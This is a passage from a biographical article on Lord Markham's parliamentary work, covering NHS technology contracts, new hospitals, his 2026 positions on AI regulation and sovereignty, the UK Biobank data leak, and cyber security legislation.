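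The MPs' committee also asked why eleven trusts had paused or never started their trials. Markham wrote that the reasons were "chiefly logistical and routine", and that 24 of the 36 trusts in the programme were already benefiting. His table mostly supports his explanation. One trust had strikes, others were upgrading their computers, and the Royal Free lost both leaders of its project. But Liverpool Heart and Chest Hospital found the product did not suit a specialist hospital, and East Sussex turned it down because its existing system already did the job.

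By June 2026, 171 trusts and 41 regional care boards had signed up, according to Westminster Brief's *Palantir*. Ministers credited the platform with nearly 100,000 extra operations and the removal of more than 600,000 patients from waiting lists (figures from Westminster Brief's *NHS*). Hennessy told MPs that the second figure was easy to misread. Some of those patients had died, had already been treated or no longer needed treatment, so removing them made the list accurate but didn't get anyone else seen sooner. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, said nobody yet knew how much would have improved without the platform. NHS England had commissioned an independent evaluation only that February, and it was not due until after ministers had to decide whether to extend the contract.

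Stan (2026) reported in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that ministers decided in November 2026 to keep Palantir until 2029 and to start a new competition in late 2027. An official review had found that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Campaigners had wanted the contract to end at once, and Hegarty (2026) complained in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that ministers could have done so. The decision shows that Lord Clement-Jones had a point about lock-in, because ministers wanted the option of leaving but could not use it in time, though it does not show that the 2023 competition was unfair.

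### New hospitals and weak concrete

The New Hospital Programme was the most expensive part of Markham's portfolio. Boris Johnson's government had promised 40 new hospitals in England by 2030, and it counted a large new wing or a major refurbishment as a new hospital.

Seven English hospitals needed replacing urgently because they were built largely of reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC), a light, bubble-filled material used from the 1950s to the 1990s that can collapse without warning. Two were already in the programme, and in May 2023 the government added the other five, aiming to replace all seven by 2030. To make room, it allowed up to eight other projects to be delayed beyond that date.

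In July 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that the government would not keep its promise as defined in 2020, and expected 32 new hospitals by 2030. It also warned that the programme's standard design, Hospital 2.0, might make hospitals too small, because the planners had assumed very full wards and shorter stays.

Markham told the Lords that the new hospitals would be at least 20% more efficient and that patients would go home sooner, which was central to his case for the design. He hoped the savings would be so large that the Treasury would ask how quickly he could build more. In November 2023, four months after the auditors' report, he assured peers that work was happening on all 40 hospitals and that they were "all very real", and offered to show them his photographs from visits to many of the sites. The auditors' criticism was about how many would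 be finished by 2030, which his assurance did not address, though work may well have been happening on all 40.

Labour dropped the 2030 deadline. Under its January 2025 timetable, the government funds the hospitals in five-year waves, a longer funding cycle of the kind Markham had welcomed. Construction of the last group will not start until between 2035 and 2039. The RAAC hospitals are in the first wave, but most are due to start construction in 2027 or 2028, so they are very unlikely to be ready by 2030.

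## Opposition spokesman on technology and AI since 2024

According to UK Parliament, Markham returned to the frontbench as a shadow minister for science, innovation and technology on 1 September 2024, two months after leaving office. Rishi Sunak was still the Conservative leader, and Kemi Badenoch kept Markham in the post when she took over that November. He shared the work in the Lords with Viscount Camrose, who had been a minister for AI under Sunak.

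His brief went well beyond AI. In November 2025 he asked why Britain gave satellite operators 25 years to bring a satellite down from low orbit when the United States allowed five. Two weeks later he asked the government to involve people with learning difficulties in designing its digital services, as the Dutch health ministry does. Both exchanges are in Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Debates between Lord Leong and Lord Markham*.

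### The end of DSIT

Markham shadowed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Andy Burnham abolished soon after becoming prime minister in July 2026. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, DSIT's work went to an enlarged business department, the culture department and the Cabinet Office, where the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, is based.

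Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, told the Lords that science and AI should no longer have a department of their own. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, said that in a business department science and AI would have to compete for attention with workers' rights and steel (City AM, *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*). Chi Onwurah, who chaired the committee that oversaw DSIT, also worried that the departments taking on its work might lack the capacity for it (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*).

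Markham's post ended on 22 July, but he continued to speak on technology in September. He took part in debates on a cyber security bill and asked about data transfers to the United States. On 10 September he spoke about Jodrell Bank, the observatory in Cheshire. Hansard's *Jodrell Bank Observatory* (2026) records that UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, was withdrawing its money. Markham pointed out that the prime minister had called the observatory safe on 1 September, but six days later a written answer described its future as a heritage and education centre.

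It is unclear whether he had a title by then. The Conservative Party's *Conservatives announce new Shadow Cabinet* (2026), dated 7 September, lists no separate post for science and technology, but it covers only the most senior spokesmen, and Markham had not been one of them. He may have carried on with the cyber security bill because he was already handling it for the opposition, but that would not explain his questions on other subjects.

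### His case on AI regulation

Markham explained his views on AI most fully in two speeches in June 2026. On 4 June he spoke for the opposition in an hour-long debate on whether Britain needs an AI law covering every sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Holmes, a Conservative who wants such a law, called the debate. The next day Markham spoke at greater length in a debate led by the Archbishop of Canterbury (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

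He wanted some regulation of AI. He thought everyone agreed that controls were needed where AI might encourage suicide, teach people to make biological weapons or produce fake nude pictures of real people. On 5 June he also accepted that concerns about "safety, alignment and control" were real. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

Markham objected to rules that would slow Britain down. He called AI "a winner-takes-all world" and argued that the countries that lead in technology also gain economic and military power. He cited the small Spanish army that defeated the Aztecs and the drones in Ukraine, which Ukrainian analysts estimated had caused 96% of Russian battlefield casualties that March. He argued that British rules would not bind other countries, let alone terrorist groups, and that if Britain alone restrained itself, it would end up "at the mercy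 of others".

He also thought no single regulator could oversee AI in fields as different as health, defence and the media, and preferred to make each existing regulator responsible for AI in its own field. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, would examine the models themselves. Both parts of this plan came from the last Conservative government, which had set up the institute.

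Technology clearly gives an army an advantage, but neither of his historical examples shows that the leader takes everything. The Spanish fought alongside many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed much of the Aztec population during the war. Many of the drones in Ukraine are cheap aircraft steered by human pilots, so advanced AI is not the main reason for their success.

"Winner-takes-all" also fits badly with Britain's position. Lord Young of Acton, another Conservative, said in the 4 June debate that the country was third in the AI race. If only the winner gains, third place is worth little, and lighter rules in Britain would hardly close the gap with the United States and China. On 5 June Markham spoke more modestly of Britain being "among the winners". That aim is more realistic, but if several countries can win, a modest delay matters less.

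His point that rules bind only those who accept them is strongest for hostile states and criminals. Companies that want to sell in Britain are easier to regulate. Lord Black, also a Conservative, had just given an example in the debate. Google had said it would give publishers more control worldwide over how it used their work, after Britain's competition regulator imposed binding requirements on its search business. Markham did not respond to this. The controls he supported would work the same way, because a British ban on fake nude pictures would also apply to foreign companies with customers in Britain.

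His argument against a single regulator does not rule out a new law either. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, also opposed a single regulator but wanted a short act requiring the existing ones to follow common principles. Markham said the Conservatives had planned "a period of non-statutory implementation" for their own framework, which leaves room for a law later, but he did not say when that period should end.

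### Objections in the debate

Several peers argued that regulating AI where people use it comes too late, because some dangers arise when a company builds a model. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, gave the example of Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had kept from public release because of its dangerous capabilities. He doubted that every company would be so careful. The Bishop of Hereford added that the risks experts warn about do not belong to any one sector, so regulating by sector would miss them.

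Markham's partial answer to this was the AI Security Institute. Baroness Lloyd, the minister replying to the debate, said that the institute had tested more than 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. But Markham described it as testing models for "the reputable producers of AI", and Lord Watson was worried about the others. Baroness Alexander, another Labour peer, had asked whether the government would make testing compulsory for high-risk models before release. Markham did not take up that idea or say what should happen if a developer refused to cooperate.

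Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, raised the separate problem that the institute was a unit inside DSIT with no statutory basis, so a future government could repurpose or close it overnight. He had proposed a bill to make it an independent body with its own legal duties. Markham heard this speech and praised the institute, and the next day he cited Tarassenko on the importance of its work, but he did not respond to the proposal in either speech. Seven weeks later the government abolished DSIT. The institute survived, but Tarassenko had been right that its position depended on ministers' decisions.

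Lord Holmes asked what would happen in a field that had no competent regulator. Markham had already finished speaking and could not reply. Baroness Lloyd's answer, which Westminster Brief printed in full, was that the regulator in each market was well placed to apply its own duties to AI. That does not address fields without a regulator, and Markham's plan has the same gap. Holmes's opening speech had included a likely example, in which AI rejects young people's job applications without their knowledge. Britain's data protection and equality regulators cover parts of this, but no regulator covers recruitment as a whole.

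He had also criticised the regulators he wanted to rely on, telling the Lords in January 2026 that they were "constantly playing catch-up with AI". On another occasion, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Lab*, he complained that Ofcom, which enforces the online safety laws, had many of the powers it needed to restrict underage use but "seems to lack the will". His policy therefore needs a way to make the existing regulators act, which he did not offer in June, though his criticisms don't show that a new regulator would do better.

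Markham ended his 4 June speech by saying that he did not know what the government's approach was. Baroness Lloyd then described an approach close to his own, in which existing regulators would deal with most AI at the point of use. She said ministers had written to 19 regulators in January asking for their plans. Labour had promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models but had since dropped the idea. The two frontbenches disagreed less with each other that day than with the many peers, including some from their own parties, who wanted a law.

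### Jobs and human relationships

In the Archbishop's debate on how AI would affect society, Markham was hopeful about work. He said that most Britons depended on farming for a living two hundred years ago and fewer than 1% do now, yet new industries employed their descendants in jobs nobody in 1800 could have imagined. He expected AI to create such jobs too, and to give every child a patient personal tutor and every citizen a health adviser that knows their medical history.

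The comparison with farming is limited because farm machinery left people free to move into work that machines could not do, while a sufficiently capable AI might also do the new jobs. Markham had sounded less certain in February, in an exchange about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. He mentioned Elon Musk's forecast of a world where robots outnumber people and people work a few hours a week, and said nobody knew whether Musk was right. He asked the government to have Britain's "best minds" prepare their own forecast. Lord Leong, the minister, replied with figures for spending on AI and did not promise a forecast.

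Markham was more cautious about AI companions and robot carers. He thought they could help people who are lonely or isolated, but feared that some would come to prefer machines to the difficulties of dealing with other people. He called for moral leadership on this but proposed no rule.

### Dependence on foreign models and cloud companies

Markham believed that Britain must lead in AI, so he persistently criticised its dependence on other countries. In June 2026, after the United States restricted foreigners' access to certain advanced models, he asked what the government was doing with its partners to keep British access reliable. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Baroness Lloyd replied that Britain was building its own capacity through a plan for AI hardware and a "sovereign AI" fund for British companies. She did not mention any talks about access.

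He was also concerned about the cloud, the remote data centres where companies and governments rent computing power. In October 2025 a failure at the American company Amazon Web Services affected the tax authority, the Home Office, the driver licensing agency and the Department for Work and Pensions. Markham pressed Lord Leong to work out the costs and the lessons. Leong pointed to changes the government had made after a failure at the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024.

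On 1 June 2026 Markham cited a warning from the Competition and Markets Authority that AI might entrench the power of a few cloud providers. He asked how the government would address this if its new fund was not designed to do so. On 20 July, according to UK Parliament, he told the Lords that technological sovereignty depends on who owns the computing infrastructure, not on where AI is regulated.

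The restrictions that summer supported his concern, since a decision in Washington can cut a British company off from the American model its product is built on. But owning the infrastructure is expensive, and the government had set aside £500 million for its sovereign AI work. Markham blamed the planning system for delaying new computing centres, but in these exchanges he did not say how much British-owned capacity the country needed or who should pay for it. His own example also counts against treating regulation as secondary, because limiting the power of cloud companies is a regulator's job.

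### UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a charity that holds genetic and medical data on 500,000 volunteers and shares it with approved researchers around the world. On 20 April 2026 it told the government that sellers were advertising its data on Alibaba's shopping sites in China. Three listings appeared to contain volunteers' data, and at least one seemed to cover all 500,000. The data did not include names, addresses or telephone numbers.

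The government traced the data to three research institutions and had the charity cut off their access. Alibaba took down the listings, and ministers believed nobody had bought the data. The charity then suspended access for everyone until it could stop researchers from downloading data. This account comes from a government statement reprinted in Parallel Parliament (2026).

Markham responded for the opposition on 28 April, saying the central issue was what the incident revealed about Britain's ability to defend itself against cyber attacks. The incident was not an attack. Lord Clement-Jones, who spoke next for the Liberal Democrats, quoted a minister's description of it as "a legitimate download" by an approved organisation.

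Markham was right about the underlying fault, though. UK Biobank relied on contracts to restrict how researchers used its data, but its system let them take a copy. He contrasted this with the NHS databanks he knew as a minister, where researchers analyse data in a closed area of the NHS's servers and cannot download it. Lord Vallance, the science minister, agreed that the solution had to be technical. He said nearly all the other British research collections already worked this way, and the government had asked UK Biobank in January to close the gap.

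A closed system cannot protect data that has already been downloaded. UK Biobank had let researchers download data freely until 2024, and Vallance warned that old copies would keep appearing for sale. Clement-Jones cited an Oxford academic's count of 198 known exposures since the previous summer. Removing names did not give complete protection either, because, as Vallance accepted, people could increasingly combine large datasets and come close to identifying someone.

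Markham also asked whether the institutions had broken their contracts and would face further penalties. In June, the chair of the charity's oversight committee answered the first question in a report by UK Biobank (2026), calling the offer for sale "a serious breach" of its agreement with the institutions.

He then recalled a 2024 attack on a company that tested blood for London hospitals. He had been amazed to learn that the company received patients' names with their samples, when a reference number would have been enough, and that it still held records up to 15 years old. He said that shortly before the election he had proposed a review of how long NHS bodies and their contractors keep data, and he asked whether it had taken place. Vallance's reply did not mention the review.

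### The data and cyber security bills

Markham linked the Biobank incident to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires organisations that provide important services to manage risks to their computer systems. He asked ministers to reconsider a Conservative proposal that the government keep a register of hostile actors who target sectors such as health. Vallance said the register was unnecessary because the bill already let ministers issue national security directions based on intelligence about threats.

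Markham suggested judging the bill by whether it would have prevented the Biobank breach. It probably would not have, because nobody broke into a system, and a register of hostile actors would have helped only if the three institutions had been on it. A ban on downloads, which he also wanted, would have been much more useful.

During the bill's committee stage in the Lords, he returned several times to what he called the distinction between cyber compliance and cyber capability. Compliance means meeting legal duties, while capability means having the people, skills and equipment to stop an attack or recover from one. A company can file every report the law requires and still have nobody who can restore its systems. The distinction is a useful warning against judging security by paperwork, although the two overlap because a law can require an organisation to prove that it can recover.

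Parallel Parliament's *European Framework Programme 10* records that he also contributed to debates on the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The bill became law in June 2025 and covers digital identity checks, the sharing of customers' data and common standards for NHS computer systems. It also made creating sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent an offence, a change that Baroness Owen, a Conservative, had campaigned for. In May 2025 a Conservative speaker backed all of her remaining amendments. An archive drawn from UK Parliament records attributes the speech to Markham, but it sometimes attributes other members' words to him, so he may not have given it.

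### Assisted dying and business interests

Outside his technology brief, Markham sat on the Lords committee that examined the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill between 14 October and 5 November 2025. The bill would let some terminally ill adults in England and Wales get medical help to end their lives.

His best-documented business interest is still in the Cignpost group, which ACOBA cleared him to rejoin as a paid director. He may also chair a biotech company. On 18 May 2026 a peer asking about food standards declared an interest as "chair of a biotech company", and an archive drawn from UK Parliament records attributes the words to Markham. The archive contains errors, so the entry is not enough to establish that he holds the post.
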